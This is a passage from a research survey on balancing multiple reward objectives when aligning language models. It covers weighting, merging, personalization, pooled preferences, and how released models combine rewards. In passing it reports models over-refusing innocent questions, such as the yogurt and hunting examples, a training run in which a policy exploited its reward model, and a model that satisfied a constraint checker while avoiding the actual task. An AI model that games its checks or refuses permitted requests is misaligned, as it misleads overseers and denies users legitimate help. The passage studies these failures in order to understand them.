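which is negative if $r_2$ tends to rise with $r_1$ but varies more. Take two answers that the reference policy gives equally often, with $r_1$ scores of 0 and 1 and $r_2$ scores of 0 and 3, and let $\beta$ be 1. With all the weight on $r_2$, the policy gives the better answer 95% of the time. With all the weight on $r_1$, it does so only 73% of the time. The user has asked for more of $r_1$ and received less, having swapped a strong push for a weak one in the same direction. Opposed rewards can't cause this, but overlapping ones can.

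Rame and colleagues tested this directly in image captioning. They merged one expert trained on BLEU1 with another trained on ROUGE and found that using the user's preference weight as the merging coefficient came close to the best available merge, whatever the preference. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks, because small errors near a smooth peak barely reduce the reward. If the loss grows with the square of the error, missing the best coefficient by 0.1 loses a twenty-fifth as much reward as missing it by 0.5.

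Their plot of each score against the coefficient is more informative. Apart from noise, both rewards changed monotonically, BLEU1 along a straight line and ROUGE along a curve. A user could have predicted the direction of both changes and, with a simple rule, the size of one. (Both metrics count overlapping words, so the two experts wanted rather similar captions.)

In other experiments in the same paper, the weighting predicted behaviour less well. In image generation, merging a little of the second expert into the first improved the score on the first expert's own reward, so putting all the weight on that reward did not maximise it. Another experiment used separate experts to locate small, medium and large objects in pictures. An equal merge of the three performed about as well as the starting model, so a user who wanted equal attention to all sizes would have gained little from the training.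 Training on a combined reward did no better on this task.

### Two questions about killing animals

Average scores don't show what a user will read. Kim and colleagues printed the answers to "Is it wrong to kill rabbits for fun?" at four weightings of two rewards, which they call "better" and "safe":

| Weighting | Position taken in the answer |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | It depends on your perspective |
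| (0.70, 0.30) | Generally considered wrong, with possible exceptions |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Not wrong, but consider the animal's welfare |
| (0, 1) | Not wrong, but consider the ethics |

The answer at (0.5, 0.5) is the same as the one at (0, 1) apart from a few garbled characters. The answer at (0.70, 0.30) takes a position found at neither end. Down the table, the answers go from neutral to disapproving to permissive, an order a reader would not guess from the weights. If the weights are listed in the order in which the paper names the rewards, the most permissive answers come from the policies with the most weight on safety.

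The jump probably occurs because these answers come from logit mixing, not from separate training runs, and the system always took the most likely next token. The mix begins with "No" whenever that token is even slightly more likely than "It", and every later token then has to follow from that opening. A small change in the weighting can therefore change the first token and, with it, the whole answer.

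Kim and colleagues use the example to show that their algorithm, which chose (0.70, 0.30), finds more varied policies than even spacing. The difference in average reward is small. With three policies, the worst-served weighting in their test lost 1.6% with the algorithm's choice and 3.2% with even spacing. A user couldn't tell from these figures that only one of the two sets of policies includes an objection to killing rabbits for fun.

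The hunting example from the start of the report is more orderly. As harmlessness gained weight, Lee and colleagues' conditioned policy gave a plain list of animals, then a list with a legal caution, then a refusal. Most people could match each answer to its weighting.

That is an easy test, though. Raising the weight from 0% to 50% added a sentence of caution, and raising it from 50% to 100% removed the answer altogether. The example doesn't show where between 50% and 100% the refusal begins, which a user choosing between 70% and 80% needs to know. Each paper also shows only one prompt, chosen as an illustration, so comparing them can't establish that conditioned policies are more predictable than logit mixing.

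### Rewards with little to trade

Sometimes two rewards barely conflict, which leaves the weighting almost no trade-off to control. For summaries of Reddit posts, Lee and colleagues used one reward for stating the main point and another for adding nothing that isn't in the post. On the starting model's summaries, the rank correlation between these rewards was −0.19, compared with about −0.65 between harmlessness and helpfulness on the assistant tasks.

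The agreement rates reported earlier help explain why this matters. If two rewards order a random pair of answers the same way 44% of the time, and the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 22% of answers are above the median on both. At 26% agreement, only about 13% are, compared with 25% for independent scores. When many answers do well on both rewards, training can push towards those answers at every weighting, and few trade-offs remain.

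The summarisation front contained many dominated points. A user who chooses one of those weightings gets summaries that score lower on one reward than another weighting's would, and no higher on the other. Exact optimisation would prevent this for any weighting that gives both rewards some weight, so the cause must be imperfect training or noise. With the alternative summary reward, for which the front had shrunk to a single point, moving the slider had no effect.

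Lee and colleagues warn that a small gap between the best-served and worst-served weightings, which suggests even treatment, can also occur when a policy ignores the weighting. A developer who wants to know whether a slider works should therefore also measure how much the answers change as the weighting changes.

### Objectives that decline in combined training

Choosing a weighting for a combined reward doesn't guarantee that every objective in it will improve. Lu and Jiang call it cross-objective interference when training improves some objectives while others get worse. They count a run as affected if one objective falls from its peak by more than both a noise margin and 15% of its range while another improves.

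An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can answer a mathematics problem in one of two ways. The long, correct answer scores 1 for accuracy, 0.2 for conciseness and 0.5 for clarity. The short, wrong one scores 0, 1 and 1. With equal weights, the combined reward is 0.57 for the correct answer and 0.67 for the wrong one. In the idealised version of training that Lu and Jiang analyse, each step multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by the same factor, so accuracy falls towards zero while the combined reward keeps rising. Raising accuracy's weight from a third to 40% and splitting the rest equally would reverse the outcome, but few people would see that from the weighting alone.

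In the main mathematics experiment, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that declined. To check that unstable training wasn't the cause, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was also trained on accuracy alone. It finished with an accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.36 when trained on all three objectives with a plain weighted sum. Its accuracy still fell from its peak, but by 0.06 instead of 0.14, so most of the decline came from combining the objectives.

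Other tasks had the same problem. Programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 while the share that passed their tests fell from 0.57 to 0.42. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Their faithfulness rose, since a four-token summary has little room for false statements, but their coverage of the article fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

The same weights can also lead to different results on different data. On a set of easier school problems, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model improved in both accuracy and clarity with a plain weighted sum, and accuracy finished at 0.85. An outsider can therefore learn little from a published weighting without the scores for each objective. The weighting may also change during the run. In the most successful version of Lu and Jiang's remedy, which raises the weight on lagging objectives, accuracy ended with 74% of the total weight.

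Lu and Jiang tested whether their covariance measure, which should be negative when a step is about to harm an objective, could give developers an early warning. In an instruction-following task, it was negative for helpfulness on 42% of training prompts, and helpfulness did decline. But it was almost never negative for accuracy in mathematics or for coverage in the news summaries, and both fell substantially. Tracking each objective's test score throughout the run is more reliable.

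Merging avoids training on the combined reward, but it may not avoid the problem, because one of the merged experts would be a policy trained only on conciseness. In these experiments, that policy's accuracy was zero. Lu and Jiang did not test merges.

### Scoring the same answers with other reward models

A user who asks for more harmlessness wants harmless answers, not a high score from one reward model. To check for this difference, Lee and colleagues rescored the answers each method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness, using reward models that had not been used in training.

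MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets. The front of Rewards-in-Context had looked respectable under the original reward models, but now fell well inside the fronts of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. This is probably because Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce answers that carry particular target scores, so it depends heavily on what those scores measure. A request for a high harmlessness score then produces text that one model scores highly but a second evaluator does not.

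On HH-RLHF, one of the datasets, the models gave different scores to refusals of innocent questions, such as the one about yogurt, and this affected every method. In the half of each front with the most weight on harmlessness, results got worse on both objectives. By the new model's scores, increasing the weight on harmlessness made the answers less harmless. The users' setting had the effect it was trained to have, but it was mislabelled.

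BeaverTails is a less clean comparison than Lee and colleagues suggest. They favour it because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct, but the question about hunting comes from BeaverTails, and refusing to name an animal that is legal to hunt is hardly correct. The new reward models can also be wrong, and there was only one per objective. Still, re-scoring requires no training or new answers, and it revealed a reversal that no plot of the training rewards could have shown.

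### Tracing an answer to an objective

For an auditor, the formula for the KL-penalised optimum is useful because it splits into parts. Comparing the probabilities of two answers $a$ and $b$ gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\big(r_i(a)-r_i(b)\big).$$

Each objective adds one term to the log ratio of two answers' probabilities, and the reference policy adds another. In the earlier example with three answers, $\beta$ was 0.5 and the shares were equal. When the full answer is compared with the partial one, helpfulness adds $+0.6$, harmlessness adds $-0.4$ and the uniform reference adds nothing. The total of 0.2 makes the full answer $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$ times as likely as the partial one, which matches their probabilities of 0.355 and 0.290.

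The same calculation for a refusal would show whether it came from the harmlessness reward or from a model that already tended to refuse. It also helps with a distinction Hayes and colleagues draw about their robot, which broke a vase to avoid the dog. A critic might think the robot overestimated the risk to the dog, or might accept the estimate but care more about the vase. In the yogurt case, the harmlessness term is large because the reward model scored the refusal wrongly, so changing the weighting would be the wrong fix.

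Predicting behaviour from the weighting does not require merging, since it applies to any policy trained on a known weighted sum of rewards. But the prediction is exact only at the optimum, which real policies don't reach. Logit mixing has an advantage because each expert's contribution to each next token can be read directly from the finished system. Parameter merging blends the experts inside the network, so their contributions can be separated only approximately.

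### Reward models with named scores

The tracing is only as reliable as the scores, and an ordinary reward model gives one number that may mix several qualities. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a score that is 40% due to helpfulness and 60% due to length. Someone who could see that split would know to correct it.

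The reward model ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called a gate sets the weight of each rating based on the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for algebra. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher reward, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for a single-score model of the same size, so using named ratings evidently didn't reduce accuracy. The benchmark doesn't test whether people can understand the ratings.

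The gate sets the weights from the prompt alone, so two answers to the same prompt are scored with the same weights, and an auditor can calculate exactly how much each objective contributes to the difference between their scores. However, the weights change from prompt to prompt, so there is no single weighting to publish.

A harder problem is that most of the ratings rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each rating:

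$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

The correction subtracts $\lambda_i$ times the verbosity score from each objective's score, with $\lambda_i$ chosen to make the correlation with verbosity zero on a reference dataset. Suppose helpfulness and verbosity have equal variance and a linear correlation of 0.8, so that $\lambda$ is 0.8. A long answer that scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.8 for verbosity ends up with 0.06, while a short one that scores 0.6 and 0.4 ends up with 0.28, so the correction reverses their ranking. The corrected score measures helpfulness beyond what length would predict, which is sensible to reward but not quite what "helpfulness" means. The correction may also become less accurate once a policy starts to produce answers unlike those in the reference dataset.

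Removing verbosity doesn't make the other ratings independent. If two scores have equal spread and a correlation of 0.9, a reward that uses only the first has a correlation of 0.975 with one that weights both equally. Policies trained on the two rewards would behave much alike, so an auditor who saw only the behaviour couldn't tell which weighting was used.

Kim and colleagues built their HelpSteer portfolios using four of ArmoRM's 19 scores, but the portfolios still performed fairly well on weightings of all 19. With three policies, the largest loss rose only from 14% to 17%, so the 19 scores probably measure far fewer separate qualities.

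Auditors can examine the inside of a reward model with *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software package. One of its tools compares the directions in the network's internal state that a model such as ArmoRM uses to compute its scores, and labels two of them "orthogonal" if they are nearly at right angles. Scores with orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent, because if long answers push the internal state along both directions at once, both scores rise together.

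Nadaf also tested whether the parts of the network that appear to produce a score really do. A reward is a sum of contributions from the network's layers, so anyone can read off each part's share. To measure a part's actual influence, Nadaf swapped its activity between a preferred and a rejected answer and recorded how much the reward changed. Over about 695 pairs of answers, the rank correlation between apparent and actual influence was −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for a reward model with a single score, so a part's apparent contribution was no guide to its actual influence. This result may not hold for each of ArmoRM's named scores, because by default the software averages the model's 19 directions and leaves out the gate.

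## Studies of people: whether weightings cover what users want

All the methods described so far start from a fixed list of reward models. A developer can provide a good policy for every weighting of those rewards and still fail some users, either because training averaged their judgements with other people's or because they care about a quality that no reward model scores.

### What one reward does with disagreement

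Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer a long answer and 20% always prefer a short one. A reward model trained on their pooled votes will learn to predict that the long answer wins 80% of the time, so it will score the long answer ln 4, or about 1.39 points, above the short one. With $\beta = 0.2$ and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often, the best policy gives the long answer $4^5 = 1{,}024$ times as often as the short one. Users who share the minority's taste will almost never get a short answer. Even with a 60% majority, the policy would give the long answer 88% of the time.

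A pooled reward gives two answers the same score when annotators split evenly between them, even though each annotator prefers one of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. Such disagreement is common. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), many annotators compared the same answers to open-ended questions and often disagreed about which was better.

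A developer who trains one reward model per group and adds up the rewards knows how much each group counts and can change it. If the developer instead trains a single reward model on pooled votes, the balance between groups depends on who happened to label the data, and no later weighting can separate the groups again.

### Pooled comparisons as an election

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers as the Borda count voting rule would, by the average share of votes each answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any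 score.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank a full answer first, a cautious one second and a refusal third. The other 40% rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer third.

| Answer | Votes against full | Votes against cautious | Votes against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

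The cautious answer gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer the full one. If the developer had left refusals out of the comparisons, the full answer would have come first. So the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers were in the data.

The majority can also get the result it wants by lying. If the 60% claim to prefer refusals to cautious answers, the cautious answer's average falls to 40% and the full answer wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is well known for giving voters an incentive to lie in this way.

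Votes also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and mentioning the grants lowers utility by one point for each of them but raises it by ten for each of the other 20%. Average utility would rise by 1.2 points, but most users would still vote against the mention. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons, however many there are. Ranking answers by votes does match ranking them by average utility if the variation between annotators is independent and has the same, reasonably regular distribution for every answer. They also warn that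 giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, since some of the most intense preferences are extreme.

The criterion an annotator used can also be hidden context. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then used them to score safe and harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts, compared with 25% for the pooled model. But on ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer, while the pooled model was right 68% of the time.

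Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of that range cut the failures of one such model from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This method is useful when nobody recorded the criterion. When the developer knows it, as with HH-RLHF, separate rewards preserve that information and let the developer choose the balance between criteria.

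### Serving the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, present an impossibility result about pooled rewards. They assume that annotators fall into groups and that each reward is a linear function of an answer's features, with parameters $\phi$ and feature vectors no longer than $D$. If group $u$ makes up a share $\eta$ of the annotators, the pooled reward's parameters $\phi^*$ differ from the group's own by at least

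$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, it is the difference between their choice probabilities. If one group picks the first of two answers 90% of the time and the other picks it 30% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 0.6. The policy trained on the pooled reward then falls short of the group's own best policy, and the guaranteed shortfall is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups.

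The "impossibility" result is less dramatic than its name suggests, because no single policy can be optimal for two groups that want different things, whatever reward it trains on. The remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose also produces a single policy. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. At each training step, the policy then optimises the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

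In the example of long and short answers, if rewards are on the same scale, this policy would give each answer half the time, whether the groups split 80/20 or 99/1. That treats the groups equally, but everyone gets the wrong length half the time. Two policies could satisfy everyone if the developer knew which one each user wanted. Which group counts as worst off can also depend on the arbitrary zero points of the groups' reward models.

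In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. Some preferred answers that an elementary school child could follow, and others preferred answers that only a doctoral student could. When the groups were equal in size, a reward model trained on both groups' pooled data predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was twice as large, accuracy for the minority fell to 49%, and when it was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42%, below the 50% expected by chance.

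Chakraborty and colleagues also compared trained policies with the starting model on three pairs of opposed groups. Judged by the minority's preference, the max-min policy beat the starting model 56% to 60% of the time, while policies trained on pooled data with a ten-to-one majority beat it 45% to 46% of the time. The max-min policy also did slightly better than the pooled policies by the majority's preference. Because the groups want opposite things, a gain for both suggests that the policies were still far from the point where helping one group hurts the other, or that 50 test prompts were too few to measure the trade-off.

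### Personalized Soups

The simulated annotators came from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023), an early test of merging models to suit individual tastes. Jang and colleagues defined three dimensions, each with two opposite preferences: answers for a child or for an expert, concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. A user picks one preference from each dimension, which gives eight combinations. Using labels from GPT-4, they trained six expert models from Tulu-7B, one per preference, then merged the three that matched a user's choices.

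The most important comparison was with a conditioned policy, whose prompt stated all three of the user's preferences. Jang and colleagues trained it on the average of three rewards across all eight combinations of preferences. They also tested the starting model with the preferences in the prompt but no further training.

GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared answers to 50 open-ended prompts. They judged each pair once per preference, and the method that won on more preferences won the pair. The table shows how often the merged experts won, leaving out ties:

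| Opponent | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preferences stated | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| Ordinary RLHF on general preference | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 55.0% | 62.5% |
| Imitation of answers GPT-4 picked | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| Conditioned policy trained on all combinations | 53.0% | 43.8% |

On the comparison that matters most here, GPT-4 slightly favoured merging over joint training, but people favoured joint training. They preferred it in 86 of 153 decided comparisons, and two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The 62.5% win rate against prompting is also doubtful, because the counts in the paper's appendix, 92 wins and 75 losses, give 55.1%.

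The tests rewarded style more than substance. When a user asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the merged policy for simple, concise and sassy answers said it was neither. When GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead of the stated preferences, ordinary RLHF ranked first. Jang and colleagues also chose which version of each policy to keep by its reward on the same 50 prompts they used for the final test.

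They favoured merging largely because it makes new preferences easier to add. They added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, by training two more experts, while the conditioned policy had to train again on all sixteen combinations. Merging then won 59% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. They argued that the amount of joint training needed grows exponentially with the number of preferences, because it has to cover every combination. Later conditioned policies weaken that argument because they don't have to. The human preference for joint training has held up better, and later results for joint adapters agree with it.

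Prompting has also become a stronger alternative. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) fitted a model of people's tastes to more than 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro's prompt included a description of a user's tastes, the fitted model predicted that users would prefer the result to Gemini's ordinary answer 68% of the time. Links alone account for 42% of the gain over a newly generated ordinary answer.

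### Inferring a weighting from a few choices

Users of Personalized Soups have to state what they want. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, infer it from choices instead. Their method, PReF, models the reward of user $i$ as

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_{ij}\, \phi_j(x, y),$$

where the base rewards $\phi_j$ are the same for everyone and the coefficients $\lambda_{ij}$ belong to the user. PReF learns the base rewards from data in which several people judged the same pairs of answers. It then shows a new user pairs for which its prediction is most uncertain, and fits the coefficients to the choices. Fifteen pairs chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

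Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF learned each volunteer's tastes from the first 15 comparisons, though the volunteers did not know this. In the other 15, they preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some of that preference may come from changes that nearly everyone likes rather than from personalisation. Showing people answers tailored to somebody else would separate the two effects.

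*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but requires the coefficients to be shares that add to one, as in a weighting. Shares are easy to use with merging or logit mixing, but they exclude some people because they can't be negative. Someone who dislikes detail needs a negative coefficient on a reward for detail, so they can get what they want only if another base reward favours brevity.

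Neither method names the base rewards. Many different sets of base rewards predict exactly the same choices if the coefficients change to match, so a coefficient has no fixed meaning. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the rewards after training, and got labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". *From Weights to Words* (2026) instead starts from named dimensions that a user can read and correct, each with a description of its low and high ends.

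### How many dimensions, and how much they help

Nobody has established how many dimensions real people's tastes have. With 40 answers per user, PReF gained little from more than six base rewards. This doesn't show that human taste has about six dimensions, because a language model supplied the judgements in this test and every extra reward adds a coefficient to estimate from the same 40 answers. *From Weights to Words* uses 15 dimensions for chatbot answers, while Fradkin and colleagues let tastes vary over accuracy, 13 features of the response and three of the model.

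A small number of directions would also leave some people out. A taste that one person in a hundred holds accounts for little of the variation in a dataset, so a method that keeps six directions will probably drop it. No mixture of those six would then fit the people who hold that taste, however many questions they answer.

Researchers disagree about the value of personal weightings even when they use the same data. PRISM is a public collection of ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models. Bose and colleagues report that, with fewer than four examples per person, their personal rewards predicted 71.0% of choices, compared with 62.5% for a pooled reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that personal information improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved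 them by 1.11.

The two teams used different predictors and baselines, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but other evidence suggests that personalisation has a small effect. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up study that re-recruited 530 PRISM participants after two years and found only marginal gains from training on an individual's own preferences. Bose and colleagues also tested 40 people who had each compared many Reddit summaries. Personal rewards beat the pooled one by 5.6 points with 100 examples from each training participant, but by only 2.8 points with 150. Some of the apparent gain from personalisation may therefore be due to a weak pooled model.

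People can differ even when gains in prediction are small. Chen and colleagues found stable differences between participants, especially in how much they valued length. But the median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. Kim and colleagues note that collecting more data from every user is costly and that tastes may change in the meantime.

These methods assume that preferences are linear, but that assumption has been tested too little. A weighted sum can't represent someone who wants cautions only in medical answers, unless the weights change with the prompt. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) warns that wrongly assuming linear preferences can, in the worst case, badly distort both the ranking of options and the apparent importance of each criterion. Even a linear model that predicts well could have this problem, because most of the compared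 pairs may never reach the threshold where it fails.

The value of a weighting also depends on how a system uses it. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that picks from ten models and compared it with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving each user one model for every prompt won 55% of the time, and choosing by the prompt alone won 54%. Generating all ten answers and picking the one that best fit the user's tastes won 65%. When the service learned a user's tastes from 40 choices and had to pick a model before seeing any answers, it won only 53% to 54%. A merged or separately trained policy also has to be chosen before it answers. It may do better, since training makes policies differ more systematically than ten ordinary chatbots do, but nobody has run that comparison.

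### What people say they want

Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important several qualities were on a scale from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, factual accuracy 89, fluency 87 and safety 81, so the averages mostly show that people consider all of these qualities important. Safety ratings varied far more than helpfulness ratings, with a standard deviation of 25 compared with 14.

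Chen and colleagues compared these priorities with the answers that people rated highly. Participants who prioritised a quality favoured models that other people considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a measure of that quality computed from the text. Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings.

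This is a problem for a slider labelled "helpfulness", because a reward model also computes its score from the text. A user may set the slider honestly and still get answers that don't match what they meant. This may also explain why prompts work much better in some studies than in others. Shenfeld and colleagues found that answers guided by instructions PRISM participants wrote themselves beat ordinary answers in 62% of comparisons, while PReF won 80% after ten choices. Fradkin and colleagues got good results from prompts that described tastes estimated from choices. Both results depended on simulated judgements.

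### Simulated raters

Simulated users are much easier to predict than people. In one test, Bose and colleagues created users by giving each a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, and their method predicted about 94% of these users' choices. For real people comparing Reddit summaries, it predicted 66%. Because every simulated user's preferences were a weighted sum, the test couldn't have revealed users whose preferences can't be expressed that way.

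Simulation can also make learning a user's preferences look too quick. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model that adapts to a handful of a user's choices without assuming a weighted sum. In a toy test, its accuracy rose from 75% with no examples to 97% with ten. But the simulated population had only two types of user, who disagreed on half of all pairs, so a model that ignored the type would be right 75% of the time. The ten examples only had to show which type the user was. Real people differ in more ways and sometimes change their minds.

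Another weakness of language models as judges, Bose and colleagues warn, is that they usually learn from pooled preferences and so undervalue minority tastes. This makes them least reliable for the users whom personalisation is meant to help. Even the human studies of merging and PReF, with 24 and 28 people, measured only immediate choices between answers, so they can't show whether people would still like a setting after using it for a month.

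### How far users should choose

The case for letting users choose is strongest for people whose preferences a pooled reward ignores. Jang and colleagues hope that separate objectives will serve uncommon preferences more fairly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for treating disagreement between annotators as information instead of noise. Merging suits this aim in one respect, because a small group can train its own expert without persuading a majority to change the shared reward.

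One argument against personalisation is that people sometimes prefer things that are bad for them or for others. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people prefer answers that agree with them and overestimate how factual assertive answers are. A system that infers tastes from choices could therefore learn to confirm a user's prejudices without being asked to. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, the service that matched models to each user's known tastes chose models with an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini. Users still valued accuracy more than any other quality, so these findings point to a risk of personalisation but don't prove that it makes answers worse.

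Harmlessness raises a different problem because it often protects someone other than the user. A preference for short answers mainly affects the user, but someone who sets the weight on harmlessness to zero may be asking for help to hurt another person. Jang and colleagues cite "Personalisation within bounds", a 2023 policy framework by Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale, whose title describes a middle position. Users could freely set length, tone and level of expertise, while the developer limits how much they can change the safety settings.

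A minimum weight on harmlessness is a poor way to set that limit, because the behaviour a given weight produces also depends heavily on $\beta$. A minimum harmlessness score limits behaviour more directly, although an average score can still hide rare, serious failures.

Plain merging also makes limits harder to enforce, because it needs an expert trained with no weight on harmlessness, which is the policy the developer wants to withhold. A company that merges on its own servers can refuse to provide that expert, but once it releases the experts' parameters, anyone can use the helpful expert alone. Training the experts on mixed rewards gives limited protection, since a merge can extrapolate beyond them. A developer who trains separate policies, or a conditioned policy, only at permitted weightings never creates the extreme policy, though someone with the parameters could still train a permitted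 policy further.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. If the developer trains the harmlessness reward on pooled labels, the majority's view of harm becomes the limit for everyone. A group with few annotators has as little influence over that limit as it had over the single reward.

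## Practice: how released models combine objectives

A company that releases a chatbot has to choose a balance between its objectives, and technical reports describe how developers do this. Most developers combine several rewards into one number. Many now also train separate experts and combine them into a single model. Either way, users normally get one policy and can't choose from a set with different trade-offs.

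### Gates, factors and penalties

Meta trained Llama 2 with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues described in *Llama 2* (2023). Only one of the two scores counted for each answer. The safety score counted if the prompt was tagged as possibly unsafe or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness score counted. This is close to applying the constraint method to each answer, because on an ordinary prompt only helpfulness matters once the answer is safe enough. Llama 2's combined reward therefore didn't weight the two objectives against each other.

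*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate combination of rewards, used to train Reflection's open model Beam. For open-ended conversation, a judge model compares Beam's answer with a fixed answer from another model and returns one of five verdicts, which is converted to a score from 0 to 1. The judge tends to rate long answers higher, so Reflection subtracts a penalty for length. It also multiplies the score by two factors, one that penalises padding and needless follow-up questions and one that penalises withholding an answer.

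Reflection added those factors after training for one objective had made the model worse on another. In some training tasks, the model played a customer-service agent and had to ask a simulated customer for information the customer had held back. The model then started asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations.

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one reward can make up for a loss on another, but if a flaw multiplies the score by a factor close to zero, no amount of quality elsewhere can make up for it. Beam's training on explicit instructions is an extreme case of multiplication. An answer earns 1 if a small program confirms that it meets the constraint and a judge confirms that it addresses the request, and otherwise it earns 0. When only the program checked answers, the model learned to satisfy the constraint while avoiding the task. For prompts with about 22 requirements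 each, rewarding only answers that met all of them worked better than averaging across the requirements.

Motif Technologies uses a similar gate for Korean conversation, according to *Motif 3* (2026). An answer with any of eight faults, such as going off topic or mixing in English needlessly, gets a reward of 0. An answer without them gets 0.5 if it is shorter than 256 tokens, 1.5 if it has 512 to 1,023, and 1 at any other length. This preference for medium length applies to everyone who uses the model, though no user chose it.

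The reward for a factual question is 1 for a correct answer, 0.666 for a partial answer, 0.333 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Leaving partial answers aside, guessing has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the model has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The developer has fixed this threshold for all users, though a doctor might want a much higher one and a quiz player a lower one.

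A judge's preference score also weights different attributes, though nobody sets the weights directly. Reflection asked people to rate answers on nine attributes and to say which answer they preferred overall. How fully an answer covered the request influenced their choices most with early versions of the model, but with later versions it mattered less and focus mattered more. Reflection therefore collected new labels every two weeks and adjusted its judges to match. The first version of its training recipe had collapsed when the policy exploited the reward model. After the changes, the automated judge predicted that Beam would beat GLM-5.2, another open model, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

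### Normalising each reward separately

When developers add rewards, the scale of each one matters, and the usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), can hide differences between them. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The resulting value determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer.

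Suppose the model gives two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If one answer earns both points and the other earns neither, the totals are 2 and 0, which normalise to +1 and −1. If both have the right format but only one is correct, the totals are 2 and 1, which also normalise to +1 and −1. The update is equally strong in both cases, although the first pair differs in both correctness and format and the second differs only in correctness.

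To fix this, Liu, Dong and colleagues proposed in *GDPO* (2026) to normalise each reward within the group before adding the results. The first pair now gets +2 and −2, while the second gets +1 and −1 because the format reward doesn't vary and so contributes nothing. The method then rescales across the whole batch to keep the updates at a stable size. It did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming.

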